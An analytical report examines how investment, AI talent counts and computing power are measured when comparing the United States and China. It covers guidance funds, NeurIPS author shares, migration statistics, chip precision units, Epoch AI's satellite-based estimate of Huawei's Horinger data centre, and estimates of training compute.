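Spreading the total evenly across years is a guess, and probably a poor one. Beraja and colleagues found that the funds' AI investment has grown steadily since 2015, so the average for recent years should be higher than $7.7 billion. But growth may have slowed. China created an average of 238 local guidance funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and 115 a year since 2019. The data stop in 2023, so any figure for 2025 depends on assumptions about the two years after that.

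Some of the state money may already be in Quid's total. According to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, state investors have led some of the largest funding rounds for Chinese AI companies. When a guidance fund and a private investor join the same round, a database normally lists the size of the whole round. Beraja and colleagues found that 4,115 of the 9,623 AI firms had received money from both government and private funds. These firms account for 52 per cent of the guidance funds' AI investment, or about $96 billion. Nobody has published how much of that $96 billion is in Quid's total.

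The table shows how the ratio changes under different assumptions, in billions of dollars.

| Measure for 2025 | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quid's private investment | 285.9 | 12.4 | 23 |
| Plus $184 billion spread over 24 years | 285.9 | 20.1 | 14 |
| Plus $184 billion spread over 10 years | 285.9 | 30.8 | 9 |
| Plus $184 billion over 10 years, with half already in Quid's total | 285.9 | 21.6 | 13 |
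| OECD venture capital, by company's country | 194.0 | 13.9 | 14 |
| OECD venture capital, by investor's country | 124.0 | 17.2 | 7 |

The United States is far ahead in every row, but the size of its lead varies by a factor of three. The rows that add state money illustrate the effect of an assumption and are not estimates for 2025.

The ratio also leaves out American government funding, although including it would make little difference. Stanford HAI counted about $5.9 billion in federal AI awards in 2024, or 2 per cent of the private total.

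In March 2025 China announced a state venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies, with a target of $138 billion. Adding the full target to China's 2025 figure would give a ratio of about 2, but it would include money for other fields and money the fund may not have spent that year.

### What companies spend themselves

The ratio also leaves out what large technology companies spend on AI themselves, mainly from revenue or borrowing. Stanford HAI's figure of more than $150 billion for Google's capital expenditure in 2025 looks too high, because Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors in October 2025 to expect $91 billion to $93 billion. Even Alphabet's figure equals about a third of all American private investment in AI and more than seven times China's.

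Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Tencent also build data centres with their own money, and Quid leaves out this spending too. Including company spending for both countries would almost certainly widen the gap in dollars, because the American cloud companies are much larger, but it could still lower the ratio. If Chinese companies spent $12.4 billion of their own money on AI, China's total would double, and American companies would have to spend $285.9 billion of their own to keep the ratio at 23.

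An analyst can't simply add capital expenditure to private investment. Some of the spending has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Some of it is abroad, such as the $6.4 billion that Google has announced for cloud infrastructure in Germany between 2026 and 2029. And AI labs use investors' money to rent computers from the cloud companies, which build data centres to meet that demand, so the same dollars can be counted in both figures.

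One way around this is to measure what a country spends on AI rather than how companies raise money. Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues (2025) did this for the European Union using national accounts, the official statistics behind GDP, in an OECD working paper, *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*. They took totals for items such as software, equipment, research and specialists' pay, and multiplied each by an estimate of AI's share, based on patents, university courses and workforce statistics. National accounts don't count buying shares as investment, so funding rounds and acquisitions can't inflate the result.

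One estimate puts EU investment in AI in 2023 at €257 billion, within a range of €220–294 billion. About 41 per cent of that is skills, including specialists' pay and training, which venture capital trackers don't measure. The estimate depends heavily on the share of spending assumed to be for AI and on which kinds of spending are included. An earlier study by the European Commission's research centre, also based on national accounts, put the EU's AI investment at €12.7–16 billion in 2020. Spending can't have grown sixteenfold or more in three years, so most of the difference must come from the method.

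The OECD's venture capital brief cites the top of the newer range, €294 billion, as about 2.4 times the world's AI venture capital in 2023. The brief seems to have divided euros by dollars, since €294 billion over $123.6 billion gives 2.4. At that year's average exchange rate, €294 billion was about $318 billion, which makes the multiple 2.6.

Fonteneau and colleagues also estimate that the United States invested about €90 billion in AI research and development in 2023, including companies' own research. Their estimate for the EU is about €33 billion, which makes the ratio 2.7 to 1. In the OECD's venture capital data for 2025, the ratio of US to EU investment is 12 to 1.

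## Counting AI researchers and workers

Governments and journalists compare countries by their "AI talent", a term with no fixed meaning. It can refer to a few thousand people who publish at the most selective conferences, or to everyone who lists machine learning on an online profile, so a country can lead on one count and trail on another.

### Four populations

The table gives a recent American figure for each of four groups that people call AI talent.

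| Group | What the source counts | United States, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Elite researchers | Authors of papers at one top conference | About 12,000 |
| Authors and inventors | People with published AI research, data or models | 220,520 |
| People with AI skills | LinkedIn members who list such skills | No published count, but possibly up to 2 million |
| AI jobs | Online adverts that ask for an AI skill | About 995,000 |

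The elite figure is an estimate based on papers from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the largest and most prestigious in the field. In March 2026 The Economist published an analysis of 600 papers from the December 2025 conference. They had almost 4,000 authors, about 32 per cent of whom worked for American organisations. The conference accepted about 5,760 papers. At the same rates, these would have about 38,000 authors, 12,000 of them at American organisations. The number of people is lower, because some wrote more than one paper.

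The Economist also ranks countries by "number of top AI researchers", with China first at 2,152 and the United States second at 1,810. But MUFG, which reproduces the ranking, notes that it is based on where each study's first author works. The ranking therefore counts papers rather than researchers. A paper with a first author in Beijing and nine co-authors in California adds one to China's total and nothing to America's.

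Stanford HAI's chart shows 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, 42 per cent of the roughly 523,000 in the 21 countries it covers. The counts come from Zeki, a data company that looks for people with visible AI work. Stanford HAI calls them "top" authors and inventors, although the US total is about 18 times the number of US-based authors at NeurIPS.

Zeki's data exclude China, so they can't support the claim in Stanford HAI's news summary, which Fortune (2026) repeated, that the United States has the most AI researchers and developers of any country "by far". According to The Economist, Digital Science, another data firm, finds that China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined.

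That comparison depends on whether students are counted as researchers. Students make up about 47 per cent of China's researchers in the Digital Science data, compared with about 30 per cent in the West. Without students, China leads the other three combined only if its full total is at least 32 per cent larger than theirs (0.70 ÷ 0.53 = 1.32).

LinkedIn's figures are shares of its members. Israel leads with 2.1 per cent, followed by Singapore with 1.8 per cent. The United States isn't among the 15 countries that Stanford HAI lists, so its share must be below the last-placed country's 0.95 per cent. LinkedIn has more than 200 million American members, so every tenth of a percentage point represents more than 200,000 people.

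Stanford HAI reports that California had 170,881 AI job adverts, 17.2 per cent of the national total, which implies about 995,000 nationwide. Lightcast counts an advert as an AI job if it names any of more than 300 skills. The list in Stanford HAI's appendix includes "interactive kiosk", "Amazon Alexa", "remote sensing" and "programmatic media buying", so an advert for someone to buy online advertising space can count as an AI job. The total also measures adverts posted during the year, not people employed, so it leaves out everyone who stayed in an AI job all year and includes vacancies that employers never filled.

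Estimates differed as widely in 2017. That year the research institute of Tencent, a Chinese internet company, estimated that there were 300,000 AI researchers and practitioners worldwide, about a third of them in universities, while Element AI, a Canadian start-up, estimated that fewer than 10,000 people had the skills for serious AI research. Tencent's figure was more than 30 times as large because it included engineers and students. People cited both figures as evidence of a shortage. A forecaster who compared Element AI's figure for 2017 with Zeki's for 2025 would conclude that the number of specialists had grown more than fiftyfold, but most of the difference comes from who counts as a specialist.

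### Origin, training and workplace

A researcher may hold a Chinese passport, have a first degree from Beijing and a doctorate from Pittsburgh, and work in California. Analysts could use any of these facts to assign the researcher to a country. Nationality is the hardest to find because papers don't list it, so analysts usually substitute the country of the researcher's first degree.

The best-known study of this kind is the Global AI Talent Tracker, by MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed. MacroPolo drew a random sample of NeurIPS papers and used LinkedIn, personal websites and other public pages to record where each author did their undergraduate and graduate studies and where they worked. According to MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, the sample was 175 papers with 675 authors for 2019, and 186 papers with 867 authors for 2022.

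MacroPolo gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points, roughly that of a random sample of 186 people. A random sample of 867 would have a margin of about 3 points. The wider margin is the right one because co-authors often work in the same laboratory, so five co-authors give less information about the whole conference than five people picked separately.

The Economist applied the same method to 2025. The 2019 and 2022 shares in the table are from MacroPolo's data.

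| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% | About 50% |
| Works in the United States | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Works in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Estimated authors, all countries | 5,500 | 12,500 | 38,000 |
| Estimated authors in the United States | 3,200 | 5,200 | 12,000 |
| Estimated authors in China | 600 | 3,500 | 14,000 |

The estimates in the last three rows multiply the number of accepted papers by the average number of authors per paper in each sample, and then by the country's share. They count a person once for each paper.

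The American share of NeurIPS authors fell by almost half while the number of American-based authors nearly quadrupled, because the conference grew about sevenfold. MacroPolo describes NeurIPS authors as roughly the top 20 per cent of AI researchers, based on the conference's acceptance rate. That rate has hardly changed, but submissions rose from 6,614 in 2019 to more than 21,000 in 2025, so "top 20 per cent" now covers far more people, which is a form of definitional drift. The shares still show that China's position has strengthened greatly relative to other countries, but they don't show that American laboratories have lost researchers.

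The same caution applies to older figures. According to MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem*, the conference had about 100 authors with Chinese first degrees in 2009 and nearly 1,000 in 2018. Their number rose almost tenfold, but their share of all authors rose only from 14 per cent to a quarter because the conference also grew.

NeurIPS is also becoming a less representative sample of AI researchers. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while much of America's leading talent works in secretive company laboratories. When an employer's rules stop an American researcher from publishing, the American share of the sample falls even though no one has left the country.

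The magazine forecasts that researchers based in China could outnumber those based in the United States by two to one in 2028 if the trend of the past decade continues. Repeating the changes from 2022 to 2025 gives China 46 per cent and the United States 22 per cent, or about two to one. But part of that trend may be a change in who publishes.

### Who stayed in the United States

The tracker compares different groups of people at different times, so it can't show what happened to any particular researcher. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and published in December 2025, fills part of this gap. Sheehan had worked on the original tracker. The two identified the 100 of its 675 authors from 2019 who had a first degree from China and were at American institutions that year, then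 looked up where each was working six years later.

Of the 100, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Among those who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. The ten who left for China included several influential people, such as Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models.

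The sample is only 100 authors, but allowing for sampling error, the true rate of staying is probably between 79 and 92 per cent. This is strong evidence that America's established Chinese researchers did not leave in large numbers. The published shares for 2019 imply that about 110 authors should have met the criteria instead of 100, most likely because those shares leave out authors whose education MacroPolo couldn't trace.

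The result is weak evidence about people who were still students in China in 2019. About a third of NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China were working or studying there in 2019, and the proportion rose to 58 per cent in 2022 and 68 per cent in 2025. The United States kept most of the researchers it already had, but a growing proportion of new researchers from China never moved there.

Another of The Economist's figures seems to conflict with the Carnegie result, but both can be right. Among NeurIPS authors with a Chinese first degree and a graduate degree from abroad, the share working in China rose from 12 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2025. This group includes people who graduated after 2019, when jobs in China were better, and leaves out anyone who no longer publishes at the conference. The Carnegie study is better for forecasting how many of today's senior researchers will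 leave the United States, while the conference shares are more useful for forecasting new arrivals.

### "50% of the world's AI researchers are Chinese"

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said at the Computex trade show in Taipei in May 2025 that 50% of AI researchers are Chinese, according to Dao Insights' *50% AI researchers are Chinese* (2025). He was arguing against American limits on chip exports to China, which stood to cost Nvidia $15 billion in sales.

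The most likely source is MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), which found that 47 per cent of top-tier researchers in 2022 came from China. It was the latest edition when Huang spoke, and newspapers had covered it widely in early 2024. The Economist's figure of about half appeared ten months after the speech, so it can't be the source.

Whether the statement is true depends on what "researchers" and "Chinese" mean.

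| Group | What makes someone "Chinese" | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS authors, 2022 | First degree from China | 47% |
| NeurIPS authors, 2025 | First degree from China | About 50% |
| NeurIPS authors, 2025 | Works for a Chinese organisation | 37% |
| NeurIPS authors at American institutions, 2025 | First degree from China | 35% |
| Contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 | Any degree from China | 15% |
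| Authors of the most elite NeurIPS papers, 2018 | Born in China | About 9% |

The GPT-5 figure comes from The Economist's check of 483 people, some of whom worked in marketing, design or management. The figure for 2018 is from MacroPolo (2019).

Huang's statement is a fair summary of the first two rows. With a margin of 7 points, the 2022 figure could be anywhere from 40 to 54 per cent. But the rows cover only authors at one conference, not all the world's AI researchers. The authors are sorted by where they took a first degree, which is an imperfect guide to nationality. It misses Chinese citizens who took that degree abroad and includes foreigners who took it in China. MacroPolo also counts Hong Kong as part of China.

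The claim then changed in several reports. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Highlights China's Rapid Rise in Global AI Race* (The Day After AI, 2025), a page about the Taipei speech, says Huang noted that about half of the world's AI researchers are "based in China". When he visited Beijing that July, the Sarawak Tribune ran a news-agency story headlined *China home to 50% of world's AI researchers*. The story paraphrases the remark, so it isn't clear whether Huang or the reporter changed the wording. By October, according to Chon's *Nvidia's Huang defends China tech talent at DC conference* (2025), he was saying that half of the researchers "come from China", which is closer to what MacroPolo measured.

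"Based in China" refers to where researchers work, and by that measure the tracker put China's share at 28 per cent in 2022, compared with 42 per cent for the United States. Anyone who read that half of the researchers were based in China would have wrongly concluded that China was well ahead. China has since passed the United States on this measure, but its share is 37 per cent, still well below half.

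The reworded claim may be closer to the truth for the broadest group. Digital Science finds that China has more active researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined, which would give it more than half of the total for those four places. Its share of the world total would be lower, because India, Japan, South Korea and others also have many researchers. But this is a different group of people, and nearly half of the Chinese researchers in it are students.

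Reports about the tracker also contain errors. Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition* cites the New York Times as saying that most of the world's AI talent earned their first degrees in the United States. If 47 per cent earned theirs in China, that would leave at most 3 per cent for all other countries combined.

A website called *The Global AI Talent Tracker* now publishes a "Version 3.0" under the name of an earlier study, but its data are unsuitable for forecasting. It puts the share of top researchers educated in China who still work there at only 11 per cent, while The Economist found 68 per cent. The site's stated coverage is every author of more than 9,000 papers at three conferences, but it counts only 4,622 people, about one for every two papers. Its figures of 11 per cent for China and 59 per cent for American institutions match the original tracker's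 2019 shares for authors from all countries.

### The 89 per cent fall in arrivals

Stanford HAI's news summary says that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has dropped 89 per cent since 2017, and 80 per cent in the last year. This is one of the most quoted findings of the 2026 AI Index, but the figures probably measure something other than how many scholars moved.

Stanford HAI's chapter on research uses data from Zeki to chart the net flow of AI authors and inventors (arrivals minus departures). For the United States, the figure was 26.0 in 2025, down from a peak of 324.6 in 2022. The summary seems to use the same chart next to the 89 per cent claim, because the note about the axes is identical.

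If the 89 per cent does refer to net flow, the summary is wrong to describe it as a fall in the number of people moving to the United States. Suppose that 400 people arrive and 164 leave in one month, a net flow of 236. In a month some years later, 180 arrive and 154 leave, a net flow of 26. The net flow has fallen by 89 per cent, but arrivals have fallen by only 55 per cent. Stanford HAI's chapter on policy says that both arrivals and departures have declined, which fits this pattern.

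The 2017 starting point is also misleading. If the figures are net flows, the two percentages imply a flow of about 236 in 2017 and 130 in 2024. The flow must therefore have risen to its peak in 2022 and then fallen sharply, so a forecaster who drew a steady decline from 2017 would get the trend wrong.

Some of the recent fall may come from late data. Zeki detects people through their papers, data and models, so a move may not show up until the person publishes something from a new address. That would lower the counts of arrivals and departures for the latest year. Zeki's data also exclude China, one of America's main sources of AI researchers, so it is unclear whether they count a researcher who moves from Beijing to Boston.

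The flows are small compared with the 220,520 people already in the United States. If the chart shows monthly averages, as its label suggests, the net gain was about 3,900 people in the peak year and about 300 in 2025. This fall could matter a great deal over time, especially if the missing arrivals are the best researchers, but it hasn't yet shrunk the American total.

Fortune correctly added that more researchers still enter the United States than leave. The Next Web (2026) reported that 80 per cent of the decline happened in the last year, which is different from an 80 per cent fall in that year. If the flow fell from 100 in 2017 to 11 in 2025, and the last year's fall was 80 per cent, the flow was 55 in 2024. The last year accounts for 44 of the 89 points lost, or about half.

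### Missing people, double posts and surnames

LinkedIn's migration figures show a much larger gain. In 2025 the United States gained 1.22 AI specialists for every 10,000 LinkedIn members, according to Stanford HAI. The country has more than 200 million members, so that is at least 24,000 people, about 80 times Zeki's net gain. LinkedIn counts a much wider group, which includes anyone with AI skills on their profile. Two charts in the same Stanford HAI chapter also disagree. The first, which covers only 2025, gives 1.22 for the United States and 5.23 for Luxembourg, while the second, which covers 2021 to 2025, gives 0.92 and 7.76. The chapter doesn't explain why their latest figures differ.

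LinkedIn's figures can't be used for mainland China, where few people use the site, so they can't measure movement between China and the United States. Coverage is uneven elsewhere too, so a country where most professionals keep an up-to-date profile will seem to have more AI talent than one where they don't.

Combining these sources can produce odd results. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reports that India leads the world in AI skills on LinkedIn and also has the largest net outflow of AI talent, at 16.9. The skills figure covers LinkedIn members, while the outflow covers authors and inventors in Zeki's data. If 16.9 is a monthly average, India loses about 200 people a year from a group of 50,460, or 0.4 per cent, so even the largest outflow in the data is very small.

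Researchers with two jobs are also hard to count by country. If a paper lists several workplaces for an author, MacroPolo's tracker uses the one in the author's email address. Stanford HAI's AI Index, which counts papers by country, credits every country where an author has a post. A professor with posts in Beijing and Singapore therefore counts toward one country in the tracker and two in the AI Index. An engineer at Tencent's American office is similarly hard to classify, because the engineer works in the United States for a Chinese employer. MacroPolo records both countries, but headlines usually give only one.

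Some studies use surnames to estimate how many researchers are Chinese. Unless someone checks the results, this method counts Americans, Singaporeans and Malaysians of Chinese descent as Chinese and misses Chinese citizens from minorities with other naming customs.

Counts of AI posts can be inaccurate when existing posts change title. Germany's 2018 AI strategy promised at least 100 additional AI professorships, and some reports say the total included existing posts. This is plausible but unproven. A university that replaces a retiring statistics professor with a machine learning specialist gains an AI professor without increasing its total number of professors. To settle the matter, the government would need to publish each post's creation date and any previous title.

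## Counting chips, data centres and computing power

Compute, or computing power, is the third main input to AI, after money and people. It comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres to train AI models and run them for users.

Computing power is more closely tied to AI capability than investment is. Investment may pay for salaries, advertising or another company's shares, but AI chips have few uses other than AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and describes this as a major driver of progress.

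A dollar also buys more compute in some countries than in others. In March 2025 the largest known AI supercomputer was xAI's Colossus in Tennessee, with 200,000 Nvidia chips, mostly H100s. Pilz and colleagues put its hardware cost at $7 billion, and their allowance for buildings adds about $3 billion. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a page in the research group's directory of AI data centres, describes a site in Inner Mongolia that cost about $6.4 billion and has the compute of 81,000 H100s. Horinger is 64 per cent of the size of Colossus by cost but 40 per cent by compute.

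### Units and precision

Analysts state compute in several units.

| Unit | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | How many AI chips a site or country has | A new chip can do several times the work of an old one |
| Operations per second (FLOP/s) | Peak speed | The figure depends on the precision |
| H100-equivalents | Peak speed divided by that of one H100 | Analysts don't all use the same precision |
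| Megawatts | Electricity available to the computers | Some chips do much more work per watt |
| Total operations (FLOP) | Work done in one training run | Developers rarely publish it |

The usual abbreviations for operations per second (FLOPS) and total operations (FLOPs) differ only in a capital letter, although the first is a speed and the second is an amount. The numbers are also so large that errors are hard to spot. A footnote in the paper by Pilz and colleagues overstates the speed of the American supercomputer Summit tenfold because one digit in an exponent is wrong.

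Precision is the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits. AI training works well with 16 and sometimes with 8, and chip designers have made these shorter formats very fast. The table uses Nvidia's specifications to give the H100's speed at each precision and the number of H100s needed to reach 300 exaFLOPS, or 300 billion billion operations per second.

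| Precision | Speed of one H100 (trillion operations per second) | H100s needed for 300 exaFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 34 | 8.8 million |
| 32-bit | 67 | 4.5 million |
| 16-bit | 989 | 303,000 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 152,000 |

China's national computing target for 2025 was 300 exaFLOPS at 32-bit precision, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). Without the precision, the same figure could mean anything from 152,000 chips to several million. Even the 32-bit row doesn't show how many AI chips China planned to have, because the target covered all of the country's computing. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high as those in the last two rows, but a chip reaches them only when it can skip calculations that involve zeros.

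*AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that China's industry ministry has a 2030 target of 9,800 exaFLOPS of "intelligent computing", the Chinese term for AI computing. This is about 33 times the 2025 target of 300 exaFLOPS, but the two targets cover different kinds of computing, and Hart's summary doesn't give the precision of the new one. Reaching 9,800 exaFLOPS would take about 5 million H100s at 8-bit precision, 10 million at 16-bit or nearly 150 million at 32-bit. The 32-bit figure is implausible, since Nvidia shipped between 2.5 million and 4.5 million H100s in 2023 and 2024 combined. Much of the apparent rise is therefore probably a change of precision, as an H100 is 15 times faster at 16-bit than at 32-bit.

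Precision also affects comparisons between countries. In the dataset that Pilz and colleagues compiled, American AI supercomputers had 4.8 times the combined speed of Chinese ones in March 2025, measured at 16-bit precision. The ratio is 7.7 in H100-equivalents, which the paper mostly calculates at the lowest precision each chip supports, down to 8-bit. The ratio is probably higher by this measure because a larger share of China's chips were types that gain little from 8-bit formats. The paper's text gives the ratio as "almost 9 times", which matches neither figure.

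All of these figures are peak speeds, which real programs don't reach. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and full of bugs. A Huawei system whose peak speed equals that of 1,000 H100s probably does less useful work than the H100s would.

### Counting sites

The number of AI supercomputers in a region can be a misleading guide to its computing power. The 2026 AI Index from Stanford HAI lists 85 public or part-public AI supercomputers in China, 44 in Europe and Central Asia, and 41 in North America. Yet Pilz and colleagues found that American AI supercomputers had 17 times the compute of those in the European Union.

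Both sets of figures come from Epoch AI's data, but Stanford HAI's chart differs greatly because it leaves out wholly private supercomputers. Companies own about 80 per cent of the computing performance in the dataset.

The chart also counts every machine as one, whatever its size. To enter the dataset, a machine needs at least 1 per cent of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer at the time it starts operating. The leader in March 2025 was 57 times as fast as the leader in 2019, so the minimum also rose 57-fold. A machine that barely qualified in 2019 still adds as much to China's count of 85 as one that barely qualified in 2025. Stanford HAI notes in a footnote that the chart is not a comprehensive measure of national compute.

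Counts of ordinary data centres are even less useful. A widely copied Statista ranking, based on the Cloudscene directory, listed 5,381 data centres in the United States and 449 in China in March 2024. But Hanso reports that in 2023 China had 633 "hyperscale and large" data centres alone, plus 14 national supercomputing centres and 60 for AI. Cloudscene helps customers find space to rent, so it probably misses many Chinese sites. Neither source's total shows how many of the buildings contain AI chips.

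### How Epoch AI measured Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 per cent of the compute of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei doesn't publish how many chips are on the site, so the estimate is based on satellite images.

Cottier and Bye started with the cooling equipment on the roofs. The type, size and number of units show how much heat they can remove, and therefore how much electricity the computers inside can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Other buildings on the campus look almost identical, so a simple count would have included them, but Cottier and Bye left them out because they have few cooling towers.

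Next they worked out when each building began operating, using clues such as moving fans and parked cars. They assumed that Huawei had filled each one with chips it had sold about four months earlier. For the three buildings in use, this gave 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. They rated the 910C at 0.76 of an H100, which made the total 81,000 H100-equivalents.

The 90 per cent confidence interval for Horinger's compute runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 has roughly 1.1 million, about 14 times the central estimate for Horinger. Even if the Colossus 2 figure is exact, Horinger could have between 3 and 12 per cent of its capacity. The central estimate will also go out of date quickly, because Epoch AI expects Horinger's fourth building to open in late December 2026. That would raise Horinger to 104,000 H100-equivalents, or about 9 per cent of Colossus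 2's capacity.

This is a much better measurement than a count of sites, but it compares only two sites. Cottier and Bye name two other Chinese data centres that may be slightly larger than Horinger. If China spreads its chips over more sites than the United States does, the national gap is smaller than 14 to 1.

### What the datasets miss

Analysts long relied on the TOP500, which has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers since 1993. It uses a 64-bit test, so it is a poor guide to AI performance. Microsoft's Eagle is about 1.3 times as fast as Japan's Fugaku on that test, but nearly 7 times as fast at 8-bit precision, because Fugaku has no chips designed for AI.

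Owners also choose whether to submit their machines to the list. Companies have little reason to, since the test takes an expensive machine away from paying work. Chinese owners stopped submitting machines in 2022, presumably to avoid attention and American sanctions. The list had 228 Chinese systems in November 2019 and 63 in November 2024. A forecaster who extended that trend would wrongly predict that China would have no supercomputers within a few years.

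Pilz and colleagues built their dataset from company announcements, news reports, TOP500 entries and searches in Chinese. They estimate that it covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and that each country's true total is therefore 5 to 10 times the recorded one. On that basis, the United States would have had 4.3–8.5 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 and China 0.6–1.1 million.

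The true ratio of American to Chinese compute is 7.7 only if the dataset covers the same share of each. If it covered 10 per cent of American compute and 20 per cent of Chinese compute, the true ratio would be about 15. With the percentages reversed, it would be about 4. Coverage varies between companies, since the dataset includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. It is also better for governments than for companies, which probably makes China look stronger than it is, because the state is involved in so many Chinese systems.

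Pilz and colleagues checked the country shares against other data and consider them reliable, but they are less sure about the trend. China's share rose from about 20 per cent in 2019 to 40 per cent in early 2022 and then fell to 15 per cent, and they can't tell whether the rise was real. With coverage this low, a single large system can noticeably change the shares.

### How many chips Huawei makes

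American export controls limit China's access to the best Nvidia chips, so forecasts of Chinese compute depend heavily on how many chips Huawei can make. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI, cited by Cottier and Bye, estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 910C chips and 600,000 910B chips by the end of March 2026. Huawei only began mass shipments of the 910C in 2025, so estimated sales of that chip alone ran at several times the annual maximum Kessler gave.

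Part of the disagreement may come from what each side counted. Kessler was talking about production capacity, while Epoch AI estimates sales, which can include chips made from parts already in stock. Huawei had obtained a large supply of processors made in Taiwan before the rules tightened. Each 910C contains two processors, so counting processors gives twice the total of counting finished chips.

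Analysts also differ about how far Huawei is behind Nvidia. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply the number of chips by the performance of each and put Huawei's output at about 4 per cent of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. That implies Huawei's starting output is below 0.5 per cent of Nvidia's 2027 output. The two percentages use different years of Nvidia's output, so Nvidia's rapid growth could explain much of this eightfold difference.

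The gap may widen before it narrows. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and China makes little of it. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte, which implies about 100 times as much compute overall. Trade policy could affect China's total compute more than Huawei does. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, if the United States allowed the export of 3 million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026, they would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

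### Where the chips are

Nvidia's sales figures by country are an unreliable guide to where its chips are, because they are based on where customers are billed, which is often not where the chips are shipped. Its annual report for the year to January 2025 listed $23.7 billion of sales to Singapore, 18 per cent of its revenue, and many people took this to mean that Singapore had received the chips. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, some commentators treated Singapore's large share of sales as evidence that it was passing chips on to China.

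The report sorted sales by billing address. Many multinational companies handle their invoices in Singapore but have the chips delivered elsewhere. Nvidia said shipments to Singapore were less than 2 per cent of its revenue, or at most $2.6 billion. At Colossus's hardware cost of $35,000 per chip, the sales billed to Singapore would amount to about 680,000 H100s, compared with 50,000 H100-equivalents for the whole European Union in the data from Pilz and colleagues.

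Some smuggling through Singapore may still have happened. In February 2025 prosecutors there charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading suppliers about where servers would end up. But billing data can't show how much smuggling there was, and shipping data shows only a chip's first destination.

The same problem affects other countries in the report. Nvidia billed $20.6 billion to Taiwan, where manufacturers build chips into servers and export many of them. Comparing national computing power using billing data would overstate Taiwan's and understate that of the countries that receive the servers.

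A dataset that sorts chips by location doesn't show who uses them. Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres over the internet, and such a dataset counts those chips under other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is larger than the combined compute of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold by March, about 690,000 H100-equivalents.

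### Estimating the compute used to train a model

Forecasters often use the compute that went into a model as a measure of its developer's strength. Developers rarely publish this figure, so outsiders estimate it.

The first is to multiply the number of chips by the speed of each, the length of the training run, and the share of peak speed that the chips reached. The second is to count the operations that the training required:

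Total operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. In models that use only some of their parameters at a time, only the active ones count towards the total.

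If a company publishes none of these numbers, an estimator has to infer them. Vladimir Nesov did this for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models in a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. He judged the models' size from assumptions about Anthropic's costs and profit margins, then estimated how much text a model of that size would train on, and arrived at 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

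In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some of the most advanced, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Nesov then revised his assumptions.

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
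| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Total operations, from the formula | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Precision | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Compute, as a number of H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |

Each assumption changed by a factor of two or less, but the total fell by a factor of four. An error in the model's size affects the total twice, because a larger model needs more operations per token and usually trains on more tokens. The number of chips fell only by half, because a 16-bit operation takes about twice as long as an 8-bit one. Nesov pointed out that Anthropic did not specify the numerical precision for its figure, so the revised guess is uncertain too.

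Epoch AI keeps a large database of training-compute estimates and grades each one by confidence. Its most confident estimates should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, the middle grade within a factor of 10, and the most speculative within a factor of about 30. Random errors would partly cancel in an average over many models, but Kaplan's statement suggests that the errors in estimates for Anthropic, at least, were mostly in one direction.

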